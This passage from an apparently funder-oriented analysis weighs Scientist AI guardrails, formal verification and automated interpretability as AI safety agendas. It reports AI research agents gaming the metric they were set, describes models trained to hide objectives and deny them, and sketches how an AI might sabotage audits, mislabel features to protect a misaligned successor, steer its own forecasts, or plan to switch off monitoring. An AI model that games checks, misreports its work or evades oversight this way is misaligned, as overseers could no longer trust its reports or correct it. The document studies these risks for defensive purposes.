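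Next to each estimate, the funder should note whether the proof, the specification or the model is the main obstacle. ARIA's red-team reports will help identify it. If most successful attacks exploit assumptions that the builders left out, faster proof-writing won't help much, and money should go to modelling and auditing specifications. If the attacks mostly fail and the teams can verify much larger programs with each cycle, the estimates for software should rise. The estimate for general AI should hardly change in either case, because none of those programs has to predict what people will do.

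## Judge what non-agentic designs can deliver

Guaranteed-safe AI becomes difficult when engineers have to write down a model of what people will do. In the Scientist AI design, a neural network would learn such a model from data and use it only to answer questions. LawZero has published a detailed design and a mathematical safety case but very little experimental evidence so far, so a funder has to judge the idea mainly on its arguments.

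### Theories, answers and uncertainty

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide Scientist AI into two parts. A theory generator proposes causal explanations of the data, and a question-answerer uses them to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. If someone asks why the grass is wet, the generator might propose rain or a sprinkler, and the question-answerer would give a probability for each.

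Both parts keep track of uncertainty. The generator doesn't pick a single winner but gives each theory a weight, following Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ prior plausibility × probability of the data under that theory

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A theory's prior plausibility halves with every extra bit of length, so a theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less plausible and has to fit the data much better to get the same weight. The question-answerer takes a weighted average over the theories and can give a margin of error for its own approximations. Ordinary training often settles on one of several equally good explanations, which is dangerous if an action would be harmful under one of the others.

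The weights are only as good as the list of theories, though. Bengio and colleagues compare the generator's task to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would start by giving it all the theories scientists already have. That is sensible, but a guardrail would still be overconfident if the generator missed the one theory under which an action does harm.

Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to give a probability, it has no memory from one question to the next, and its training should give it no goals.

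### Checking a software patch

Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a patch on a hospital's computers. A guardrail allows for several plausible meanings of "harm", and its threshold for blocking the patch is a 0.05 probability of harm. The numbers in this example are illustrative. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system, also uses an example in which an agent proposes a patch.

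Under theory A, the patch only fixes a bug, and the chance of harm is 0.001. Under theory B, it also disrupts another program that the hospital needs, and the chance is 0.2. The evidence so far gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

which is below 0.05, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the patch.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more cautious rule. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the chance of harm that theory predicts, then uses the chance of harm from the theory with the largest product as its estimate. The products are 0.0009 for A and 0.02 for B, so the cautious bound is B's 0.2, and the guardrail blocks the patch.

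This rule is less cautious than assuming the worst. If a theory C has a weight of one in a million and the patch is certain to do harm under it, its product is 0.000001, far below B's, so C doesn't affect the decision. Without such a limit, a guardrail could hardly approve anything, because someone can always think of a theory under which an action ends in disaster.

New evidence can reverse the decision. Suppose engineers install the patch on 20 test copies of the system and nothing goes wrong. The chance of that is about 98% under A and 1.2% under B, so B's weight falls from 0.1 to about 0.0013. A now has the larger product, the cautious bound drops to 0.001, and both rules allow the patch.

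Bengio and colleagues proved that after enough independent observations, the true chance of harm is no higher than the cautious bound. The proof requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, and they don't specify how many observations are enough. They also derived bounds for observations that depend on one another, a more realistic case for an agent that keeps changing its surroundings.

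A guardrail that checks one action at a time can miss a risk that builds up over many actions. If the agent proposes 50 patches like the original, a guardrail that uses the average approves them all. If the same theory holds for every patch, the chance that at least one does harm is about 5% under A and nearly 100% under B, or 14% overall. Developers could set a risk budget for a whole month as well as a threshold for each action.

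The same method can screen answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system declines to answer. LawZero compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent. That suits a chatbot, but an agent that can cause harm by doing nothing would need a safe backup, like the gatekeepers in guaranteed-safe AI.

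### What the safety case proves

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives LawZero's fullest argument, which begins with the training data. To keep the predictor from imitating people, the data would record most sentences as facts about who said what. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society has claimed that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, and training would make the predictor estimate the probability that the claim is true. Only measurements, proofs and the results of running code would count as facts from the start. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the intended result to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

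Training must also be "consequence-invariant", the formal version of LawZero's rule against rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out even keeping whichever version of the predictor proved most accurate after release, because a version could score well by influencing people so that its predictions came true.

The theorem concerns "dangerous" predictors, meaning those that would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place. It sorts all possible predictors into bands by their training error and states that

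chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%.

The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that a finite C exists. How useful the result is depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm would require a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^–20,000.

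They offer that number only to give a sense of scale. It is so small because they calculated it as if the errors were independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. A network that had learned to underrate one kind of psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one predictor in 1,000 had learned to do this, R would be at least 0.001, and with C at 1,000 the theorem would guarantee only that the chance is at most 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity of dangerous predictors "can collapse" if harmful errors correlate with common kinds of variation between networks.

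They argue that C is small because training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This seems reasonable, but nobody can calculate C or R for a real network. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove it.

The safety case also leaves out several ways for things to go wrong:

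- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- people who misuse accurate answers
- hostile inputs designed to fool the predictor
- agents that developers build on top of the predictor
- several predictors that interact with one another

A funder can treat the theorem as a clear statement of what LawZero needs to show, but not yet as evidence that a real predictor would be safe.

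### The experimental record

The 2026 safety case reports no experiments. It specifies what the program that sorts facts from claims must do, but doesn't supply the program. The 2024 guardrail paper follows its proofs with one experiment, and leaves open how to represent harm and how to estimate the probabilities well enough for practical use. As of the 2025 proposal, researchers had trained networks to generate and weigh causal theories only in narrow subjects, and only with theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models to handle.

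LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on existing language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and colleagues took open models with 8 to 32 billion weights, disturbed their internal activity at one sentence, and asked them which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these kinds of disturbance during training, so a model might be able to recognise that it is being trained. This finding is a reason to worry about current models, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

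Only theory supports the claims that matter most to a funder: that the new training produces honest answers, that dangerous predictors are rare, and that the result can match ordinary models. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible. His judgement deserves some weight because he knows the unpublished work, but a small working predictor would be much stronger evidence.

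### Can a predictor stay a predictor?

A user could easily turn a predictor into an agent by writing a short program that prompts it to predict what a capable agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and repeats. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and propose guardrails on questions, security around the system, and laws. None of these would stop someone who had stolen the weights and removed the guardrail.

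The design still has an advantage over an ordinary agent because its goal is in a program people can read. But a readable goal can lead to a plan nobody wanted. Switching off a monitoring system helps achieve many goals, and a good predictor of capable agents would account for that. Bengio and colleagues concede that asking for plans could bring such risks back.

It is harder to tell whether goals could develop inside the predictor without anyone adding them. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to doubt it. A theory with a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe, which lowers its weight, and a network that uses computation for scheming has less left for accurate prediction. The 2026 safety case adds an Explainer, a component that must state in words the claims behind an answer. The predictor then checks how probable each claim is, so a made-up justification should lead to inconsistencies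 that training penalises.

These are good reasons to expect fewer hidden goals than in a chatbot, but weaker reasons to expect none, because the network may have knowledge that it cannot put into words. Researchers call the problem of getting at such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), and Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough, since such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. That holds for the ideal predictor, but experiments are needed to find out how closely a trained network would approach that ideal.

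Even an honest predictor can change what it predicts. Suppose depositors would stay calm if it published a 5% chance that their bank will fail, but would withdraw their money if it published 90%, and that either forecast would be accurate once published. A predictor with a hidden preference could then publish whichever forecast made its preferred outcome more likely and still be accurate.

Under the 2025 proposal, the predictor would forecast what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the predictor's influence, but the forecast may no longer be accurate once people read it. In the 2026 version, the predictor estimates the effect of publishing each number, and a separate program chooses between the consistent forecasts by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one that does less harm. This is convincing for the bank, where people can see the loop, but less so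 when thousands of answers each have a small influence and nobody thinks to look for a loop.

### Would anyone choose it over an agent?

Companies want AI that can book a flight or fix code, not just estimate whether a fix would work. Wiblin says this was the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently, and reports that Bengio believes his planned agent would keep the predictor's safety guarantees. The published safety case doesn't support that belief yet, because it explicitly excludes agents. A funder should ask for a version of the argument that covers agents before relying on those guarantees.

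Some valuable work doesn't need an agent. For instance, Scientist AI could suggest the experiment that would best distinguish between competing theories, and people could run it. That would appeal more to a drug company than to a company that wants to automate its customer service.

Whether the predictor could match leading models in knowledge and reasoning is a separate question. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. The 2026 paper argues that the same architecture, data and computing power should preserve everything a language model learns about text, but it doesn't test this. It also expresses the hope that learning theories will take less data than learning answers. AlphaGo, for example, became superhuman at Go by practising on games generated from rules that fit on a page. However, Bengio and colleagues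 note that this kind of method has generally done worse when the AI has to learn the rules for itself, as it would in the real world.

The worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late applies mainly to its use as a replacement. If a predictor matched the best models of 2026 but arrived in 2029, few customers would switch to it, although it might still be useful for checking other systems.

### As a check and as a replacement

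LawZero is working on the check first. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the immediate goal is a tool companies could attach to existing models, and that a completely new model might come "at the end". Using a check doesn't require an agreement to stop building agents, and one cooperative company would be enough to start.

The safety case doesn't cover the version that could arrive soonest, a guardrail that Bengio and colleagues planned to build by adapting an existing language model. The 2026 argument requires a predictor trained only on the sorted data, which rules out starting from such a model. An adapted guardrail could therefore inherit the human-like goals that the design is meant to avoid. It may still be worth having, but a funder should judge it by its test results, as with any other monitor.

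A non-agentic guardrail would also have to improve on the monitors companies already use. Suppose an existing monitor misses 20 of every 100 harmful actions, and a new guardrail catches 80% of harmful actions when tested alone. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the guardrail catches 16 of the 20 and 4 get through. If both come from similar language models and miss mostly the same actions, the guardrail might catch only 5, and 15 get through. A guardrail trained from scratch would be more likely to make different mistakes, but training it takes longer and costs more.

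Bengio and colleagues add that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. LawZero is too small to keep pace with the leading companies on its own, so its guardrail will probably depend on one of them for a model or computing power.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe must be wrong about at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the labelling program on itself and then does the opposite of what the label predicts. If the label is "unsafe", though, the agent behaves safely, and the mistake is only a false alarm. A guardrail can make fewer dangerous mistakes by blocking whenever it is unsure, but it will then raise more false alarms. These block useful work, which companies under competitive pressure may be unwilling to accept.

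A replacement would remove more of the risk, because there would be fewer dangerous agents to check. But its success depends on more conditions: the new training must work at full scale, the predictor must be good enough to attract customers, and enough developers must stop selling agents with goals of their own. If each condition had an illustrative 30% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all three would be 2.7%.

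### What to write down

A funder should list the use of non-agentic AI as a check on agents separately from its use as a replacement for them. The estimates below are judgements and assume that LawZero receives most of the money Canada and Germany have promised.

| Outcome | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| A major AI company regularly uses a guardrail based on Scientist AI | 25% | 45% |
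| Such a guardrail is in use and catches clearly more than ordinary monitors of similar cost | 10% | 25% |
| A predictor trained from scratch replaces agents for a large share of advanced AI work | Under 1% | 2–4% |

The middle row matters most for a grant made now, since a guardrail that only matches existing monitors adds little. The funder should note beside each figure whether the product starts from an existing language model, because the 2026 theorem doesn't apply to products that do.

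One experiment would improve all three estimates. Researchers could train two models of the same size on the same text with the same computing power, one as an ordinary language model and the other as a Scientist AI predictor. They could compare how accurate the models are, how much their answers shift when a user states an opinion, and how many harmful actions each catches at the same rate of false alarms. If the predictor did better on harmful actions at several sizes, the funder could reasonably double the middle row. If the predictor fell further behind in accuracy as the models grew, the funder should cut the bottom row to almost nothing and keep funding the guardrail only if it still caught actions that other monitors missed.

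## Forecast how much of the research AI will do

AI agents already write proofs, run interpretability experiments and look for flaws in other models. If they will soon do most of the work in a research agenda, a funder might stop paying people to do it, or might pay for what the agents will need. AI will probably speed up research most where a computer can easily check the results, which favours formal proofs over interpretability. Guaranteed-safe AI as a whole would benefit much less than formal proofs, because people still have to decide what to prove.

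### Why proofs suit AI researchers

In a formal language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a professor or from an AI guessing at random. If an AI gets 999 attempts wrong and one right, the kernel identifies the correct proof and nobody has to read the failures. Few other kinds of research can be checked this way. If an AI wrote a thousand essays arguing that a model is safe and only one argument was sound, somebody would have to read through the essays to find it.

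The kernel is also useful for training AI. In his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple pointed out that a proof is much harder to fake than a passed software test, because it has to cover every case, not just the ones somebody thought to test. He expected AI companies to want proof tasks for training their next models.

The weakness is the specification, which may omit something we want. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. That omission is easy to spot, but it is much harder to spot what is missing from a specification of "harm".

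### What AI has proved so far

In "vericoding", an AI takes a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports how nine language models did on thousands of these tasks in three programming languages. The models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

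Those scores are more than a year old and almost certainly too low for today's models. Each model had only five attempts at most tasks and no special training. On an older test that supplies the program and asks only for the proof, the best model's score had risen from 68% to 89% in little more than a year. But most of the vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models failed more often when their solutions were longer. ARIA's projects on security-critical software should give a better idea of how well AI handles larger programs.

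Bursuc and colleagues also read a sample of the successful solutions. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. So roughly a quarter of these proofs were valid but proved something other than what people had intended. The researchers also had to block shortcuts, such as a command that tells the checker to assume something false, from which anything can be proved. Tegmark, a leading advocate of provable safety, co-wrote the paper, so it is unlikely to exaggerate these problems.

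AI has gone further in mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues report that in August 2025 a system called Seed-Prover scored 99.6% on MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. The best score in mid-2024 had been 50%. Seed-Prover also solved over half of PutnamBench, another set of formal problems. Together with a geometry program, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

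Progress this fast suggests that finding proofs will not hold back guaranteed-safe AI for long. It provides little evidence about the rest of the agenda, because competition problems come with an exact statement to prove, and nobody can yet write one for the safety of a general AI.

### Automated interpretability

Researchers began by automating feature naming, one of the most repetitive jobs in interpretability. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) then trained models to turn activations directly into text. One copy of a model describes the activations, another tries to reconstruct them from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction.

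Dubach (2026) reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that this method won an auditing game 12–15% of the time, four to five times as often as the baselines. Dubach also explains that the descriptions sound like an inner monologue because the developers began the training with text in which another model had imagined what such thoughts would sound like. The descriptions' fluent style is therefore not evidence that they are accurate.

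Other researchers have automated whole audits. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents. The first tried the blind contest in which three of four human teams had found a model's hidden objective, and succeeded in only 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixing on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%, but both figures may be too high because Anthropic had used the same contest to develop the agent. The second agent writes tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of its runs produced a test that could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. The third looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many conversations it flagged.

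*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, was less encouraging about interpretability tools. It used 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and to deny them when asked. An agent that could only converse with the models identified the behaviour about 37% of the time, even with up to ten guesses. The best tools, which raised this above 50%, used a second AI to write a wide variety of prompts and didn't look inside the model.

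Tools that read or alter activations helped mainly with easier targets. The full paper, *AuditBench* (2026), reports that these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and left it at about 34% on another. Some individual gains were much larger than these averages. In one group, a tool that answers questions about activations raised detection of a hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. But agents often failed to use good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents used a helpful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and didn't recognise it as the answer.

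These studies used planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell to 1 in 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

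After collecting thousands of these experiments, they asked another agent to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result held with agents from three companies and after an overnight attempt to optimise how the agent used the tools. The tools often revealed both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but they almost never indicated that one caused the other. This is a serious setback for automated interpretability, though a narrow one, because the study excluded methods such as steering that change a model's activations. The AI investigators worked well without looking inside the model, and each investigation cost only one or two dollars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still lists making such tools useful to agents as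 an open problem.

Agents that explain circuits have done somewhat better. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits that researchers had built from known programs. The best agents assigned 79% of components to the right category and correctly described 83% of the circuits' overall tasks. Their explanations of individual components were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually made sensible guesses but went wrong when they tried to test them. Only 52% of the code GPT-5.4 ran finished without an error.

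It is hard even to score the agents on circuits from real models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that seemed competitive with human experts on six published circuits. But the agent's underlying model had apparently memorised at least one of the published answers, and some of those answers were doubtful. For example, experts had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but in a check of 150 texts it attended most strongly to that word or fragment only 42% of the time.

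Interpretability has no equivalent of a proof kernel. Researchers could score most of these agents only because they had planted the flaw or built the circuit themselves, or could rerun the prompt. When an agent investigates a new model for an unknown flaw, there is no known answer to check its report against, so a person has to decide whether to believe it.

### Can researchers give interpretability a score?

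In *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, Pfau and Irving propose a way to score interpretability methods. One AI studies a network and develops a method for interpreting it. A second AI then uses the method on tasks the first has never seen, such as predicting which extra training example would improve the network most. The method scores well if it makes the second AI more accurate or lets it use less computation. Pfau and Irving expect about 25 tasks to be enough.

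They estimated that AI would need to handle research tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours to automate the whole process, and gave a 66% interval of 2027 to 2030 for when it would. METR's recent measurements suggest the early end of that range. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach 40 hours in early 2027 and 1,000 hours in mid-2028. But those measurements come from tasks with checkable answers, so the dates mean little unless the research can be scored reliably too.

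Automation might not produce the understanding safety researchers want, either. Pfau and Irving gave only a 5% chance that the first wave of automated progress would level off at a full explanation of a network. They gave 35% to a partial explanation that predicts much of the network's behaviour, and 15% to methods that ignore the internals performing best on every task. A partial explanation might help distinguish a model that deliberately underperforms from one that simply fails. They saw less reason to expect it to reveal a plan that extends far beyond any text used to develop the method.

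Their proposal also doesn't cover research that tries to make a vague idea precise, such as what it means for an AI to accept correction. Nobody can define a score for that in advance. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly divides research into three kinds: work that improves a number, work that resembles ordinary science, in which experiments or mathematics can show that an idea is wrong, and conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the first two kinds, and suggests using AI to run many experiments on how people could evaluate the third.

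Two experiments at Anthropic support the optimism about work that can be scored. In the first, a weak model taught a stronger one, and researchers measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability the teaching closed. Two people closed 23% of the gap in seven days. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. The best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on code, but it produced no significant improvement in one of Anthropic's commercial models.

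A follow-up later in 2026 had more success with a commercial model. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet's best method had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on alignment tests, while the released model closed 72%. The agents mostly refined methods that researchers had already published. For example, 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used the same published technique. Agents like these could quickly improve a probe or a guardrail, but the experiments give much less reason to expect them to find a new way of understanding networks.

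Evidence about automating research on non-agentic designs is indirect, so a forecast has to start from the tasks involved. For Scientist AI, AI agents could write the program that sorts facts from claims, run training experiments and measure how accurate the predictor is. They could also formalize LawZero's theorems in Lean. They would have more trouble showing that dangerous predictors are rare, or deciding what a guardrail should count as harm, because nobody has a reliable way to score either. On current evidence, AI will probably speed up building a predictor much more than arguing that it is safe.

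### When AI researchers mislead people

In Anthropic's first experiment, some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In the follow-up, a monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most attempts because the agents' written reasoning tends to reveal them, but it warns that future models' reasoning may not.

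An agent can also mislead people without meaning to. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest. They worry especially about combining many results into one judgement of whether a model is safe, because results from similar agents may all be wrong for the same reason.

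Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly scheming, and ten studies all find nothing. Each study is half as likely to find nothing if the model is scheming as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.01%. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and amount to a single study, it falls only to about 5%. A company that wrongly treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 500.

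Irving and Pfau also co-wrote that paper, so their optimism about automating interpretability and this warning come partly from the same people. The two views are compatible because an AI can be very good at inventing methods that score well while people remain bad at judging what the scores imply about safety.

Deliberate sabotage would be worse. An AI that wanted to protect a misaligned successor could describe a dangerous feature as harmless, or do mediocre work and pass it off as its best. Spot checks can easily miss false descriptions. If 5 of 200 feature descriptions are false and people recheck 20 at random, they have only about a 41% chance of picking any of the false ones. A proof kernel, by contrast, checks every step of every proof. A saboteur could still propose a specification with a deliberate gap, so people would have to review the specifications even if they never read a proof.

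Anthropic has tested whether its audits would catch a model trained to sabotage the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three such models and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is reassuring about crude sabotage, but the researchers hadn't trained the three models to hide what they were doing, which a capable schemer would presumably try to do.

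### How one slow step limits the whole

Even very fast AI may not speed up a research project much if people still have to do part of it. Let p be the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s the number of times faster AI does that part. If the steps happen one after another,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 – p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work 20 times faster, a project that used to take 100 days needs 20 days for the human part and 4 for the AI's, so it finishes about 4.2 times faster. If AI does only 50% of the work, the project takes 52.5 days, which is about 1.9 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI, the speedups would rise only to 5 times and 2 times.

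Speeding up the human part can therefore save more time than improving the AI. In the 24-day project, doubling the AI's speed saves two days, while better tools that halve the human part save ten. But if the AI produces so many results that human review grows from 20 days to 40, the project takes 44 days and the speed-up falls to about 2.3.

AI already does part of the work of safety testing. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, sets up test scenarios, runs the model and picks out the most interesting conversations. People still write its starting instructions and decide what the results mean.

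The table applies the formula to four kinds of work, assuming AI does its share 20 times faster. The shares are illustrative guesses for about 2028, based on how much of each kind of work a computer or a quick experiment can check.

| Kind of research | Share AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software with an agreed specification | 80% | 4.2 times |
| Interpretability tools with a scored test | 70% | 3.0 times |
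| A Scientist AI predictor and its safety case | 50% | 1.9 times |
| Specifications and world models for general AI | 30% | 1.4 times |

These figures apply only to research, but a new method also needs engineering and adoption. A design might need three years of research, two of engineering and two of adoption, starting now. If AI made only the research 4.2 times faster, the design would be in use around the autumn of 2031 instead of at the end of 2033. If AI sped up the engineering equally, the date would move to early 2030. Adoption would then take up nearly two thirds of the total time, so speeding up the research further could hardly move the date.

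### Spend less, or spend on what AI will need?

This forecast is a reason to spend less on work that AI will soon do cheaply. ARIA acted on a similar forecast when it dropped its plan to fund specialised AI. The same reasoning applies to paying people to write routine proofs, name features or explain small circuits. Anthropic's first group of automated researchers cost about $22 an hour, so a million dollars would buy roughly 45,000 hours of similar work, or more than 20 years of full-time labour. A three-year grant that pays people for work agents could do in 2028 is probably a poor use of money, unless the results are needed before then or the work trains people who will later supervise the agents.

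One could also conclude the opposite, that an agenda deserves more effort because AI is about to make it productive. If proofs become very easy to produce, a good specification becomes more valuable, because many teams can use it at once. Interpretability agents need models with known flaws to practise on, tests they haven't seen and tools they can use well. People need time and training to review what the agents produce. Much of this has to be in place before the agents are ready, or they will spend their first months optimising the wrong thing.

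These conclusions conflict only if a funder applies them to a whole agenda. Within guaranteed-safe AI, it makes sense to spend less on proof-writing and more on specifications and world models. Within interpretability, money should move from labelling features to blind tests with hidden answers and experiments that measure how often reviewers miss planted errors. For non-agentic designs, the best investment is probably a small predictor and a fair test against an ordinary model, which agents could then improve. When an application doesn't fit these categories, it helps to ask how anyone would find out that the result was wrong. The work can probably wait for better AI if a computer could show the error within a day, but it should start now if experts would have to argue about the result for months.

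The case for waiting also depends on somebody paying for AI to do the work. Arb Research lists most of the industry as funding research that uses AI to make AI safer, so a foundation has little reason to pay for the general technique. But Carlsmith warns that companies may not give automated safety research enough computing power, staff or time, even once AI can do it well. Companies may be especially reluctant to devote computing power to designs that compete with their own products. A foundation that cuts a grant because agents will soon do the work should therefore keep some of the money to pay for those agents. With a deadline in 2028, there may be only a few months to use them, and the saved money will be of little use if nobody has prepared the tests and specifications by then.

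## Check where the agendas help each other and where they fail together

The estimates so far treat each agenda on its own, but progress in one could make another more useful, and one problem could make two fail at once. Researchers have demonstrated links between interpretability and formal proof, though only on small networks. Links involving Scientist AI are still proposals. The shared risks are less speculative than these links and probably matter more to a funder today.

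### Turning a network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are valuable mainly because they learn so well. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently, and engineers can prove that ordinary software has particular properties. So they want to use interpretability tools to turn networks into verified code, and run that code instead of the networks.

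In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a running memory. Their program turns the memory into whole numbers, lists its possible states, finds a formula for moving between them and writes the result in Python. For example, a network that reports whether a string has an odd number of 1s needs only two states, and the formula is to switch state at every 1. The method solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. It doesn't learn from human code, so it might recover an algorithm that nobody has written down.

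In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They translate the whole network into a program, then delete every line that barely affects the output. The initial program can be enormous because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. One network that found the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which they cut to three. The short program counts how often each character appears and picks the most common one.

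Among the tasks where a network could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training, this worked on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed on the networks that couldn't handle longer inputs. Those networks may have learned shortcuts instead of a short algorithm.

Huang and colleagues counted a program as faithful if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. A safety proof about such a program would not apply to the network, because the network could behave dangerously on the other 10%. Running the program instead of the network avoids this problem, but then the program has to do everything customers wanted from the network. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a "Discrete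 Transformer", a variant designed for the purpose. Such designs may make extraction easier, but somebody would have to persuade developers to use them.

### Shortening proofs about a network

If nobody can replace the network with code, a proof has to be about the network itself. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the mistakes. This is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible texts of only 100 tokens.

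Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* how an explanation of a network can shorten a proof of its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all 16.8 million inputs took about 2^47 operations per network and proved an average accuracy of 99.92%. They then found that the networks give far more weight to larger numbers, copy the number with the most weight, and almost ignore the order of the numbers.

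With part of this explanation, the researchers had to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. This took about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer, and proved an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that used the whole explanation took only 2^21 operations, but it guaranteed an accuracy of only 70.2%.

The networks were as accurate as before. The guarantee was weaker because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose 20 parts of a network each have an unexplained error of up to 0.1, and the answer is correct as long as the total error is below 1. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically no more than about 0.45. But the proof has to allow for a total of 2, so it can't guarantee that the answer is correct. Gross and colleagues call these compounding errors a key challenge, and larger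 networks have many more parts. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. Those would help against accidents but much less against an opponent who searches for the exceptions.

Researchers can also use these proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed level of performance. A better explanation should give a stronger guarantee for the same amount of computation, and Gross and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Interpretability needs such a score, but so far it works only on networks that pose no safety concern.

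### Checking circuits with proof tools

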